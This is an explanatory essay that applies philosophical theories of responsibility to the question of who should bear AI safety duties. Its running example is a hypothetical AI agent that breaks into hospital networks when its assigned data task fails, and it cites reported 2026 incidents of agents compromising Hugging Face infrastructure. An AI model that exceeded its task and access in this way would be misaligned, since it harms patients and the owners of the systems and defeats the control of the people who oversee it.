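# Who should bear AI safety duties: developers, compute suppliers or the people exposed to the risk

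## The actors, and what it means to assign a safety duty

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a safety duty is an obligation to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems before it occurs. Several groups could bear such duties. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models. Compute suppliers are the chip makers and cloud providers that sell the processors and rent out the computing power needed for training. Governments can make rules for all of them. Some of the work might also fall to exposed parties, meaning the people and organisations that an AI system could harm, whether or not they use one. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have offered different grounds for choosing among these groups, and those grounds often support different choices.

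Suppose a developer trains an AI agent, a model that can plan and act on computer systems without a person approving each step. The developer rents computing power from a cloud provider, whose data centres run on chips that another firm designed. A business then offers the agent to its customers, and one of them gives it the ordinary job of collecting some data. When the normal route to the data fails, the agent looks for another way in and breaks into hospital networks that run outdated software. Systems go down, and patients come to harm. A total of 1,000 hospitals run the same software and are at risk.

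The hospitals are invented, but AI agents have behaved in similar ways before. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reviews incidents between May and September 2026 in which AI agents under training or evaluation reached real outside systems. In July, agents based on an internal OpenAI research model compromised part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No human directed that attack, although people had built the agents' environment, granted their access and set their tasks. An independent laboratory also found agents that probed public data providers for weaknesses when ordinary retrieval failed.

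A disaster like the one at the hospitals would lead to investigations, lawsuits and claims for compensation. A safety duty concerns what each actor should have done before the break-in. The developer could have tested the agent more thoroughly, and the cloud provider could have asked what its customer was training. The business could have given the agent fewer permissions, each of the 1,000 hospitals could have updated its software, and the government could have required any of these steps. Each of them can also point to somebody else who might have acted.

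### Who the actors are

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace about 9,700 organisations. They call an organisation "upstream" of another if it provides something the other needs for its AI work, and they call the recipient "downstream". Seven kinds of actor matter most for the hospital case.

| Actor | What it contributes | Its place in the hospital case |
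|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs or sells the processors on which models train and run | Sold the chips, perhaps years earlier |
| Cloud provider | Owns data centres and lets others use the computing power in them | Rented the developer its training capacity |
| Developer | Creates and trains the model | Shaped what the agent could do and decided how to test it |
| Deployer | Adapts the model and offers it for a particular use | Set the agent's permissions and connected it to the internet |
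| User | Gives the system its task | Asked for data and expected no attack |
| Exposed party | Contributes nothing to the agent, but has something that the agent could damage | The 1,000 hospitals and their patients |
| Government | Regulates, supports and buys AI | Could set rules for every other actor |

The list leaves out suppliers of training data, investors, universities and standards bodies, all of which Cen and colleagues include. It also puts hospitals and patients in one row, although a hospital can update its software and a patient on the ward can do nothing about it. The hospital also has duties to that patient that are unrelated to AI.

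Knowledge is also spread along the chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know the limitations of their models but not how others will use them. Deployers, often smaller and less technically capable, adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs. Users know their own purposes best but may never hear of failures found further up the chain. Commercial confidentiality is part of the reason, but a supplier may also not know that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when one firm's technology interacts with another's.

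In the hospital case, the developer might know that the agent sometimes looks for a way round an obstacle, the deployer might know that it has open access to the internet, and the hospitals might know that their software is old, but nobody knows all three. Reed and colleagues conclude that placing the whole regulatory burden on one party would make that party answer for things it doesn't know about or control. Microsoft, which rents out computing power and develops models, funded their research. A large supplier wouldn't obviously benefit from their argument, though, since Reed and colleagues want regulators to look further up the chain than they do now.

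One firm often holds several of these roles. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Vahdat (2026) explains in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google uses them to train and run its Gemini models, rents them to cloud customers and lets customers install them in their own data centres. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, counts nearly 100 TPU customers, including frontier developers. In a version of the hospital case, Google could therefore be the chip maker, cloud provider and developer, or it could be only the chip maker, with a competitor training the agent in a data centre that Google does not own.

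It is clearer to attach a safety duty to a role than to a named company, because one company can have several roles. A firm that sells chips and also trains models may owe much more as a developer than as a seller. It also cannot claim, as a separate chip maker might, that it did not know what the developer was doing.

### Duty, cause, blame, liability and repair

"Who was responsible for the hospitals?" could mean at least five things. In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the different meanings of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain, which Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reproduces. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors judged him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. The courts then held him responsible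 in criminal and civil proceedings. The captain always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Hart distinguished four senses of the word: the duties of a role, causation, the mental capacity to answer for one's conduct, and liability.

The philosopher Nicole Vincent distinguishes six concepts of responsibility in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2011), adding two to Hart's four. One is responsibility for an outcome, as when people hold the captain to account for the wreck. The other is the virtue of being a responsible person. Vincent also sets out how the concepts depend on one another. Causing an outcome is never enough to make someone answerable for it, because every outcome has many causes. It also matters whose job it was to prevent the outcome.

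A safety duty is one of the duties that Hart and Vincent attach to roles. Vincent (2009), in *Responsibility*, warns against reading "role" too narrowly, because such duties can come from many sources besides a formal post. They also tend to grow with ability. In Vincent's example, an unruly boy of 17 has more duties than his well-behaved sister of eight, at least partly because he is capable of more, and for the same reason he is open to more blame.

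*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses a test from legal theory on which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. For the break-in, such a set would include the chips, the rented computing power, the training, the internet connection, the user's request and the old software. If any one of these were missing, the rest of the set would not be enough to produce the harm. The chips count as a cause even though the developer could have bought others, because they were a needed part of what actually happened. On this test, everybody from the chip maker to the hospital was a cause. This is useful to an investigator but is very little help in deciding who should have acted.

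Porter and colleagues hold that an actor deserves blame only if it was a cause of the harm and also could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. The user who asked for data probably doesn't meet the foresight condition. A developer that had watched the agent attack other networks in testing and released it unchanged would meet all four.

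Someone can be legally liable without being to blame. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if, as in Johnson's example, it did everything possible to make the product safe. An employer may likewise have to pay for an employee's wrongdoing.

The duty to repair requires an actor to compensate the victims and put right what can be put right. It is easy to confuse with a safety duty because both concern what someone must do next, and Vincent classes liability as forward-looking. But a duty to repair begins with the harm, while a safety duty applies beforehand, so a developer that skips its tests has breached its safety duty even if no harm follows and there is nothing to repair.

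In one version of the hospital case, these fall on different parties. Suppose the developer found the dangerous behaviour, reduced it as far as it could and clearly warned the deployer to keep the agent off the open internet, but the deployer ignored the warning. All the firms in the chain, and the hospitals too, were causes of the harm, but the deployer is to blame. A strict product-liability law might still make the developer pay. The hospitals have to treat the injured patients whoever was at fault, and the government may end up compensating them if the developer goes bankrupt. The developer had a safety duty and may well have met it, while the deployer had one and broke it. A government agency that knew about the old software might also have had one, even though it did nothing to bring about the attack.

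Lemieux and Abouzeid keep the same distinctions when they map the 2026 incidents. They assign most of the forward-looking responsibility to developers and smaller shares to deployers, operators who run an agent, and platforms such as software registries. They add that a party's control over a risk is a reason to consider it for a preventive duty, but does not prove that it has a legal duty.

The AI agent itself bears none of the safety duty because, as Porter and colleagues argue, AI systems cannot choose to act differently. Lemieux and Abouzeid also observe that the system controls none of the conditions that produced its conduct. A rule such as "The agent should stop when it meets a locked door" is therefore an instruction to whoever trains the agent.

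### When a duty is misplaced

A duty is misplaced if its bearer cannot carry it out or lacks an adequate moral connection to the risk, or if the duty relieves an actor who is better placed to prevent the harm.

The most obvious reason not to assign an actor a duty is that the actor cannot carry it out. A rural hospital with one technician cannot hold off an agent that finds new flaws faster than anyone can fix them, and a rule requiring it to do so protects no patients. Porter and colleagues argue that the duties of any role must be practically achievable, given the actor's capabilities and the support available. Their example of a duty that fails this test is requiring the driver of an automated car to take back control in an instant. Support matters because a duty that is hopeless for the technician alone may be reasonable once somebody pays for a security team.

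An actor may be able to help and still be the wrong one to assign a duty to. A large bank has good security engineers, who could probably repair the networks of a fair number of the 1,000 hospitals. But the bank did not train, supply or deploy the agent, and it is not responsible for the patients, so most people would look to other actors first. People disagree about what connection to a harm an actor must have before it has a duty to prevent it, and some would say that the power to prevent a grave harm is enough when nobody else will act. The hospitals are a harder case because they are responsible for the patients, but the agent is not theirs. Lemieux and Abouzeid hold that a victim's ability to take a precaution does not by itself establish a duty to take it. The duty depends on proportionality, on the victim's resources and on some independent legal or contractual obligation.

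The remaining fault is displacement, where a duty on one actor excuses another. Porter and colleagues describe a similar problem with blame and liability, which tend to fall on the nearest human operator even when the failure was wider. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. Displacement can also happen before any harm occurs. For example, a regulator might order 1,000 hospitals to update their software and then treat the order as a reason to let the developer release the agent with little testing. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), one expert called assigning responsibility to affected people "misplacing accountability".

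Displacement can also run in the other direction. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) supports strong obligations on frontier developers but warns policymakers against treating these obligations as complete substitutes for decisions further downstream, such as who may authorise a particular action inside a business. A deployer that stops checking because the developer has tested the system makes this mistake. So nobody can detect displacement by looking at a single duty. For example, an order to update hospital software may be sound if the developer must also test its agent, but misplaced otherwise.

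Agency-based accounts base a safety duty on facts about whoever bears it, such as what the developer did, knew, controls or can do. Rights-based accounts start from the claims of the people exposed to the risk and then assign the duty to protect them. Their defenders disagree about who bears that duty. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) explains that some place human-rights duties first on states, while others place them directly on everyone, possibly including the makers of new technology.

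## Duties based on what an agent did, controls or can do

Agency-based accounts assign duties mainly according to whether an actor created the risk, decides the features on which the risk depends, or is able to reduce the risk. (Philosophers use "agent" for anyone who can act and answer for it, but "actor" avoids confusion with AI agents.) A frontier developer usually meets all three conditions, so they are easy to confuse. But each can hold without the others, and they are then reasons to assign duties to different actors.

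### Contribution, control and capacity

The contribution principle is a relative of the "polluter pays" rule, on which a factory that poisons a river must clean it up or compensate the victims. The political philosopher David Miller gives two reasons for that rule in *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008). It discourages would-be polluters, and it recognises that people affect the world around them and should answer for the bad effects as well as enjoy the good ones. Applied to the developer in the hospital case, before any harm occurs, the principle gives this argument:

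1. An actor that creates a serious risk to other people has a duty to reduce it.
2. By training and releasing an AI agent that breaks into networks, the developer helps to create a serious risk to the 1,000 hospitals.
3. The developer therefore has a duty to reduce that risk.

Under the control principle, it doesn't matter who started the risk. What matters is who makes the decisions that determine how large it is.

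1. An actor that decides the features on which a serious risk depends has a duty to decide them with care for the people at risk.
2. The deployer decides the AI agent's permissions and internet access, and the chance of a break-in depends on both.
3. The deployer therefore has a duty to set them with care for the hospitals.

The capacity principle can assign a duty to any agent able to reduce the risk, even a large bank whose only link to the risk is that its security engineers could repair hospital networks.

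1. An actor that can greatly reduce a serious risk to other people, at a reasonable cost to itself, has a duty to do so.
2. The bank could repair many of the hospitals' networks at a reasonable cost.
3. The bank therefore has a duty to repair them.

All three arguments are valid, so anyone who rejects a conclusion has to reject a premise. Most people would probably reject the first premise of the argument about the bank, or accept it only where nobody with closer ties to the risk will act. Changing a few details of the hospital case shows how much the principles differ.

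| Actor | Created the risk? | Decides the features that determine it? | Able to reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that runs the AI agent on its own servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer that let anyone download the model | Yes | Not after the release | Only a little |
| Company that buys the developer a week before the break-in | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developer that has gone bankrupt | Yes | No | No |
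| The bank | No | No | Yes |

The bankrupt developer may have done more than anyone else to create the risk, but giving it a duty now would not protect patients.

### Where each principle runs into trouble

Miller warns that people in the climate debate tend to accept a principle too readily when it assigns the burden to the countries they already had in mind. The same could easily happen with AI, because the developer looks like the obvious bearer of the duty and all three principles can support that answer. Cases where the answer is less obvious are therefore better tests of the principles.

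Contribution is a difficult basis for assigning duties to remote suppliers. Under the test that Porter and colleagues use, both the chip maker and the hospitals with their old software were causes of the break-in. If any causal contribution is enough, the duty extends to a firm that sold some processors years earlier, and then to that firm's own suppliers.

One way to narrow these duties is to limit them to foreseeable consequences. Dzah (2017), in *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice*, explains that Miller holds people responsible for consequences that a reasonable person would have foreseen, even if they did not foresee them. A chip maker that sold general-purpose processors to an unknown buyer some years ago could hardly have foreseen a raid on hospitals, but that is harder to say of a sale made after the incidents of 2026. As the record of incidents grows, suppliers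 have less excuse for failing to foresee such harm. A separate question is when selling something useful to a wrongdoer makes the seller complicit.

Another way is to divide the duty by the size of each contribution, but someone would have to measure the contributions. Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, calls this a "disentanglement problem". Each actor's conduct is so mixed up with everyone else's that it is next to impossible to say how much each has contributed. Iwaki finds the problem no easier for companies and countries than for individuals. The hospital case is simpler than Iwaki's subject, the world economy, but nobody could say what percentage of the break-in came from the training and what percentage from the internet connection, because it could not have happened without both.

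Actors may also be unsure whether they have contributed at all. Barry (2005) argues that people who accept a contribution principle need rules of evidence for such cases, and that these should differ greatly from the rules of criminal and even civil courts, where wrongly holding someone responsible is a more serious worry. The argument is even stronger for a safety duty, because a developer that waited for proof beyond reasonable doubt that its AI agent breaks into hospitals would not act until after a break-in.

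A common objection to "polluter pays" is that polluters may not have known they were causing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* reports that some critics would exempt greenhouse gas emissions from before 1990, because the danger was not widely known. Others reply that a country can be liable for harm even if it was not morally at fault. A safety duty mostly avoids this dispute because it concerns what to do next. If a developer releases an AI agent in January and learns in March that the agent attacks networks, ignorance does not excuse leaving it running in April, though it may excuse the release.

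Basing duties on control is difficult because a company's control depends on how it designed its product. Suppose one developer runs its AI agent only on its own servers and can switch it off within minutes. A competitor lets anyone download the same kind of model and cannot recall the copies. If the duty depends on who has control when the danger appears, the competitor owes less than the first developer because it built a system nobody can stop. A cloud provider could similarly reduce its duties by designing its service so that it never sees what its customers are running.

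One way to repair the control principle is to apply it at the design stage. The risk depends on whether anyone will be able to stop the AI agent, and the competitor decided that. It therefore had a duty to take care over that decision, even though it has little control today. But a company can have a legitimate reason to give up control. A cloud provider, for example, may make its customers' data unreadable to its own staff because customers such as hospitals want their records kept confidential. Somebody has to judge which designs are reasonable, and the control principle contains no standard for doing so.

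Control can also be divided so that nobody decides the overall risk. The developer shapes the AI agent's tendency to look for a way round obstacles, and the deployer decides how much of the internet it can reach. The tendency or the access might be tolerable alone, but the danger comes from combining them. Each firm may have taken reasonable care on the assumption that the other had done the same.

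Iwaki points out that it may be much easier to find out what each actor can do about a problem than how much each has contributed to it. The capacity principle treats ability as a reason for having a duty. This makes it stronger than "ought implies can", which only makes ability a condition of having any duty.

Assigning duties by capacity gives companies a reason not to build capacity. Suppose one cloud provider spends heavily on a team that can detect dangerous AI agents, and a competitor spends nothing. Under the capacity principle, the duty to act falls on the provider with the team, so the competitor saves the cost of both the team and the work. Over time, this would reduce the total capacity available. A duty to become capable would remove the incentive, but it would have to be assigned to someone, and the natural candidates are those who create or control the risk. The capacity principle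 would then depend on the principles based on what an agent did and what it controls.

It also matters whose capacity a duty is based on. Stephanie Collins's *Distributing States' Duties* (2015) gives the example of medical care for climate refugees. If the United Kingdom has a duty to provide this care because it is able to, it doesn't follow that British doctors should bear the cost. The duty is based on the country's ability to train and pay doctors, so taxpayers should bear the cost. Similarly, the bank's engineers may be the right people to repair the hospitals' networks while the government pays.

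A final problem is that many actors may be capable at once. If 40 companies could each help the hospitals, all 40 have the same reason to act and none knows which hospitals to start with. Iwaki calls this a "coordination problem" and proposes that the people affected settle it in a democratic forum.

### Miller's connection theory

None of the three principles works well alone, so one response is to use several together. Miller first developed such a theory in *Distributing responsibilities* (2001). It concerns what he calls remedial responsibility, a special obligation to put a bad situation right. Applying it means first judging that it would be unacceptable to leave certain people as they are, then looking for connections between those people and the actors who might help them.

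In the 2001 paper, the connections were causal responsibility, moral responsibility, capacity and community. Miller's 2007 book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* added outcome responsibility and benefit. Dzah phrases all six as questions, which can also be asked of the actors in the hospital case.

| Connection | Question | A possible answer in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Did the actor help to bring the situation about? | Every firm in the chain, and the hospitals |
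| Moral responsibility | Is it to blame? | A deployer that ignored the developer's warning |
| Outcome responsibility | Did its conduct foreseeably lead there, with or without fault? | A developer that tested carefully but knew some risk remained |
| Capacity | Can it put the situation right? | The government, a cloud provider or the bank |
| Community | Does it belong to a community with the people affected? | The patients' own government |
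| Benefit | Has it gained, even if it played no part in causing the situation? | An investor in the developer |

Outcome responsibility, the least familiar of these, does not require wrongdoing. If a better shop opens across the street and takes an older shop's customers, the new shop is responsible for that outcome but owes its competitor nothing. In other cases, an equally innocent actor may have to make good a loss. Outcome responsibility is therefore a reason to consider an actor for a duty, but it does not settle whether the actor has one.

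Miller wrote the theory for nations with duties to people in poverty, and it needs some adapting to cover a supply chain. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, argues that Miller's reasons extend to other bodies whose members share an identity, such as churches and professions. A chip maker and a hospital on another continent share no such identity, so parties like these will often lack the community connection. The theory also started from suffering that already exists, but in his climate lectures Miller asks a similar question about harm still to be prevented. He asks it because, if the duty belongs to "human beings collectively", each of them can pass it to someone else, and that reason applies equally well to AI.

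The theory does not rank the six connections. In a passage that Brooks quotes, Miller says that "there is no algorithm" for weighing them and that people have to rely on their intuitions. The right weights seem to depend on the circumstances. Collins adapts an example of Miller's in which a mountaineer is hurt and needs help getting down. If the injury is serious, the strongest member of the team should go with him, and if it is slight, perhaps his closest friend should. If another member caused the accident, that person may be the right one to help.

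Intuition gives less guidance when the actors are companies and the stakes are large, but Dzah would at least fix the order of the questions. The first step is to rule out any actor that cannot put the situation right, and the second is to choose among the rest by their other connections to it. Suppose a six-year-old boy has scattered his toys over the living room. He seems the right person to clear them up because he made the mess, but if he is too ill, his parents will have to ask one of his older sisters. This procedure rules out the bankrupt developer immediately. The bank remains a candidate, but the duty probably falls on actors with more connections to the hospitals.

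Brooks (2002) objects in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that the theory may let those who caused the harm escape. A state could be causally and morally responsible for suffering elsewhere, yet the duty to remedy it could fall to another state. Brooks adds that no international mechanism would make that other state help or hold the guilty one to account.

This could happen with AI. Suppose the developer is small and nearly out of money, while the cloud provider is rich, has profited from renting out the computing power and is in the same country as the hospitals. The developer has the causal, moral and outcome connections, and the provider has capacity, benefit and community. Somebody weighing these by intuition might reasonably assign the duty to the provider, leaving the developer with none.

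Miller could answer that his list includes both causing harm and being to blame for it, so the developer is at least a candidate. Choosing someone else to help also doesn't cancel the developer's blame or what it owes the victims. This defence is fair when the harm has already happened, since a court can pursue the developer while the provider helps. It is weaker for a safety duty, because if the developer tests less on account of the provider's checks, it avoids responsibility before any harm occurs, and the hospitals may be no safer than before.

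### Young's social connection model

All of this assumes that we can identify who caused the bad situation. The political theorist Iris Marion Young studied cases where thousands of people produce an injustice by doing ordinary, accepted things. Her main example was the sweatshop. She argues in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) that obligations of justice arise from the social processes that connect people, whether or not they live under the same political institutions.

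Young contrasts her social connection model of responsibility with a liability model. Under the liability model, as the Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004) summarises it, only those directly responsible for an injustice have to answer for it. Under the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce the injustice shares a responsibility to change them, which they can do only by acting together. Someone who buys a shirt does nothing morally wrong, as *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) explains, but is still connected to the people who sewed it. Young calls this responsibility political, to distinguish it from moral and legal responsibility.

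The liability model suits a deployer that ignored a clear warning. It is less useful for explaining why the AI agent had so many targets. Suppose the hospitals had put off updating their software because they were short of money, and several developers had cut testing time because their competitors had. Each decision might be defensible on its own. Punishing one deployer would leave the next AI agent with the same 1,000 targets.

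Young offers four parameters for working out what each actor should do when everyone shares a responsibility: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Without them, a shared responsibility might seem to require nothing of anyone in particular.

Power is influence over the processes that produce the harm, and a large chip maker with few competitors has a good deal of it. Privilege belongs to those who benefit from current arrangements and could change them without serious hardship, such as the developer's investors. Interest is a stake in change, which the hospitals plainly have. Young concludes that victims share the responsibility too, a contested claim. Collective ability is the advantage of already being organised. A single rural hospital would struggle to get a reply from a software supplier, but a national hospital association could press every supplier at once.

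One problem with Young's model is how widely it spreads responsibility. Buying a shirt is enough of a connection to count, so using an AI product or having a pension invested in a chip maker might be enough too. That reaches even further than the contribution principle, and who must do what then depends almost entirely on the four parameters. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) raises another problem, arguing that the model plays down the culpability of the American people, as a political collective, for re-electing George W. Bush and so voting to continue the Iraq war. The model could play down a developer's culpability in the same way, because the developer's share of a very wide responsibility might look small even if it had ignored its own test results.

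The same article objects that Young has found a new ground for holding people responsible, not a separate kind of responsibility as she thought. If that is right, her model is easier to combine with the others. Taking part in a harmful process becomes one more connection to weigh, and it need not weaken the duties of a developer that has many stronger connections.

### When one source of duty runs out

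Collins offers a more exact way to combine the grounds of a duty, which she calls its sources. She asks how a group should divide the burden of a duty among its members. In her example, five teenagers do odd jobs together. One of them, Tim, chats instead of watching his feet, and a bookcase slides down the stairs and breaks a child's foot. All five should immediately lift the bookcase as hard as they can. But if the duty to pay the medical bill comes entirely from negligence, and only Tim was negligent, Tim should pay all of it. Splitting the bill equally would be unfair to the friends who had been careful, and would give everyone less reason to watch their feet.

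The example suggests that different grounds for a duty may matter at different times. While the AI agent is still inside the hospitals' networks, whoever can shut it out should do so. That capacity is a much weaker reason for the same actor to pay for everything afterwards.

When a duty has several sources, Collins would divide its cost among them by weight, then charge each member according to how far each source applies to them. This leaves a shortfall if a source applies to nobody. In her hypothetical example, Australia owes Aboriginal people $1 billion in reparations, with 50% of the duty based on past wrongdoing, 30% on the capacity to repair relations and 20% on having benefited. If no living Australian took part in the wrongdoing, $500 million is left unassigned. Collins would divide that amount between the other two sources in proportion to their weights, so that capacity accounts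 for 60% of the total and benefit for 40%.

This holds only if the remaining sources justify the full amount without appeal to wrongdoing. If they could justify only $0.5 billion, members should pay only that much.

The method can be extended to the bankrupt developer, although Collins doesn't discuss companies in a supply chain. Suppose it costs $100 million to make the 1,000 hospitals safe, and the duty to pay rests 50% on contribution, 30% on capacity and 20% on benefit. The developer was the only significant contributor and has no money left. Topping up would put $60 million on those best able to pay and $40 million on those who profited. If capacity and benefit could justify charging only $70 million in total, the hospitals would still be $30 million short, and changing the percentages wouldn't make it fair to charge anyone for the rest.

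A state can divide costs this way because it can tax its members. Nobody has that power over a chip maker, a cloud provider and an investor unless a government takes it on. Topping up also brings back the problem with Tim, because a developer that expects others to cover its share has less reason to insure itself or keep money in reserve. The scheme would therefore need a way to collect from developers while they are still solvent.

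### How responsibility itself should be distributed

Whoever assigns safety duties also influences who will later be guilty of neglecting them. The philosopher Victor Tadros examines this kind of influence in *Distributing Responsibility* (2020). He imagines a teacher deciding which of two very similar seven-year-old boys, Billy or Bobby, to seat next to Jack. Whichever boy sits there will become Jack's friend and, at 20, will let Jack talk him into a serious assault. The victim suffers the same either way. The young man who commits the assault is responsible for it, even though the other would have committed it if the teacher had chosen differently.

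Tadros argues that being responsible for a wrong is bad for the wrongdoer, even if nobody finds out. He asked people whether, if they were Billy's parents, they would prefer him to be guilty and never suspected, or innocent and wrongly punished, as long as the punishment was not too severe. Most preferred him to be innocent, though Tadros admits that his polling was unscientific. If responsibility for wrongdoing is a burden, people can share it out fairly or unfairly. A teacher who could foresee all this should toss a coin for the seats. If she could instead put the boys together, so that each committed a lesser wrong and the victim was no worse off overall, Tadros thinks she should.

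Safety arrangements can put people in the same position as the person sitting next to Jack. Suppose the deployer requires one technician on the night shift to approve every unusual step the AI agent takes, with hundreds of these steps an hour. Eventually the technician approves one without reading it, and that step is the break-in. The technician is responsible for being careless, but the deployer chose an arrangement in which someone was almost certain to be careless. On Tadros's view, the deployer had a reason to choose differently for the technician's sake as well as the patients', perhaps by blocking such steps automatically or by giving several people enough time to read them.

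Tadros writes about responsibility for what people do, not about duties, and his argument depends on what makes a person's life go well. A chip maker has no life that wrongdoing could make worse, so there is no similar reason to spread wrongdoing evenly between it and a developer. His argument does apply to the employees and users to whom companies and regulators assign the duties.

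## Duties based on the rights of people exposed to risk

A developer that creates or controls a risk may have a duty to reduce it, but that doesn't settle who is owed the duty. The developer might owe it to society in general, or only to its regulator. On a rights-based account, the developer owes the duty to the patients in the 1,000 hospitals, and wrongs each of them if it neglects that duty.

To have a claim-right is to be owed a duty by someone else, called the correlative duty. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, gives the example of your right against another person that he not break your nose. Other things being equal, he ought not to break it, and you may defend yourself if he tries. Some rights come with no such duty. A driver may have a right to park in an empty public space, but nobody has to keep the space free for her.

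Because the developer owes its duty to the patient, she has a complaint of her own if it skips its tests. She might also be able to release it from the duty by agreeing to the risk. It is less clear whether a regulator or a majority of voters could release it on her behalf.

### Shue's three duties

The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that some rights, including those to physical security and subsistence, are basic because people cannot enjoy any other right without them. Shue held that every basic right creates three duties: to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from deprivation by others, and to aid those who are deprived anyway.

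Shue argued that a right to security is worth little without police, courts and the taxes that fund them. He was replying to the common view that security is a "negative" right, which others can respect by doing nothing, while subsistence is a "positive" right that somebody has to pay for. *Legal Duties*, by the Center for Economic and Social Rights, makes a similar point about free speech. It adds that most scholars and activists now divide all human-rights duties along much the same lines, into duties to respect, protect and fulfil.

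In the hospital case, each duty falls mainly on a different actor.

| Shue's duty | What it would require | Main bearer |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid depriving | Not releasing an AI agent that breaks into hospital networks | Developer |
| To protect | Making developers test their agents, and checking that they do | Government |
| To aid | Treating patients when the systems go down | Hospitals |

Aid comes after the break-in, but hospitals have to prepare for it beforehand by keeping paper records and planning where to send patients. That preparation is a safety duty, though it can't replace the developer's duty, because Shue intended all three duties to apply together.

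Shue divided the duty to protect into two tasks. One is to enforce the duty not to deprive, and the other is to design institutions so that nobody has a strong incentive to break it. A government that fined developers after every break-in would be enforcing the duty, but it would be neglecting institutional design if competition still led all developers to cut their testing time.

A right can require only so much protection. Shue thought that society should guarantee basic rights against "standard threats", meaning common and serious threats that people can do something about. An AI agent breaking into a hospital would hardly have counted as a standard threat a few years ago, but the incidents of 2026 make it much more like one.

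### A right against risk

Suppose the developer releases its AI agent without testing it and, by luck, the agent never interacts with a hospital's systems, so no patient is harmed. If the patients' only right is not to be harmed, the developer has not violated it. A rights-based account of safety duties therefore seems to need a further right not to be put at risk.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, supports a right not to have risks imposed on us with a case of Russian roulette. A man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never finds out. The neighbour has suffered no injury or fear, yet most people would think the man had violated his rights. No amount of fun could have justified the act, a bystander could have used force to stop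 it, and the state could punish it.

It is hard to base duties on the rights of people exposed to risk, because almost everything people do puts someone at risk. In 1974 Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm would violate a right, and Hansson (2004) takes up the question in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive through a town. Smith gives the example of making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour.

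One solution is to say that a risk violates nobody's rights if its probability is below some threshold. Nozick objected that people who believe in rights think stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so they have no principled reason to ignore small probabilities when they don't ignore small harms.

Smith describes two further difficulties with thresholds. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and the man picks his revolver at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of death is one in 600,000, which is under the threshold, but a bystander would surely still be justified in stopping him. The second difficulty concerns risks spread over many people. If a factory owner tips a chemical into a river and each of a million people downstream has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being harmed, the owner violates nobody's rights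 under the same threshold, even though the chance that at least one person is harmed is about 63%.

If each of the 1,000 hospitals has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a fatal break-in, the chance of at least one is again about 63%. In practice the risks would not be independent, because the hospitals all run the same software. The chance of any break-in might be smaller, and the chance of hundreds together larger. A threshold applied to each hospital alone would not reflect this difference.

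The philosopher David McCarthy accepts that even making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, but holds that a good enough reason can make the infringement permissible. Smith objects that if wanting toast is a good enough reason to infringe a right, the right can't be worth much.

Smith's own answer is to measure risk by how abnormal the harm would be, as well as how probable. If making toast killed a neighbour, people would look for an explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. If a game of Russian roulette killed the neighbour, nobody would need a special explanation, however many revolvers there were. Smith proposes that people have a right against actions whose harmful results would be fairly normal in this sense.

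This applies easily to a developer that has seen its AI agent attack other networks in testing. A later break-in would need no special explanation, even if the developer had calculated that one was unlikely. It is harder to apply to a new kind of model, because nobody yet knows what is normal for it, and a developer might even prefer not to find out.

### Hansson's and Oberdiek's answers

Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. The task is to say when, and adding up harms and benefits isn't enough. In one of Hansson's cases, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. On average, 10 people would die if they release the gas, and 0.9 if they send the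 repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person might still refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. Spreading a risk over many people can therefore be a reason to accept it, although it can also hide the risk.

Hansson tries out five rules for when it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk, correcting each in the next.

| It is acceptable to expose a person to a risk only if ... | Hansson's objection |
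|---|---|
| 1. a greater benefit outweighs it | The benefit may all go to somebody else |
| 2. a greater benefit to that person outweighs it | This could stop all traffic, because she gains nothing from most strangers' driving |
| 3. it meets rule 2, or others face the same risk and she gains from the whole arrangement | People could exchange only risks of the same kind |
| 4. it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | One class could do all the dangerous work and be barely better off than outside society |
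| 5. it is part of such a system, and the system is equitable | None: this is Hansson's proposal |

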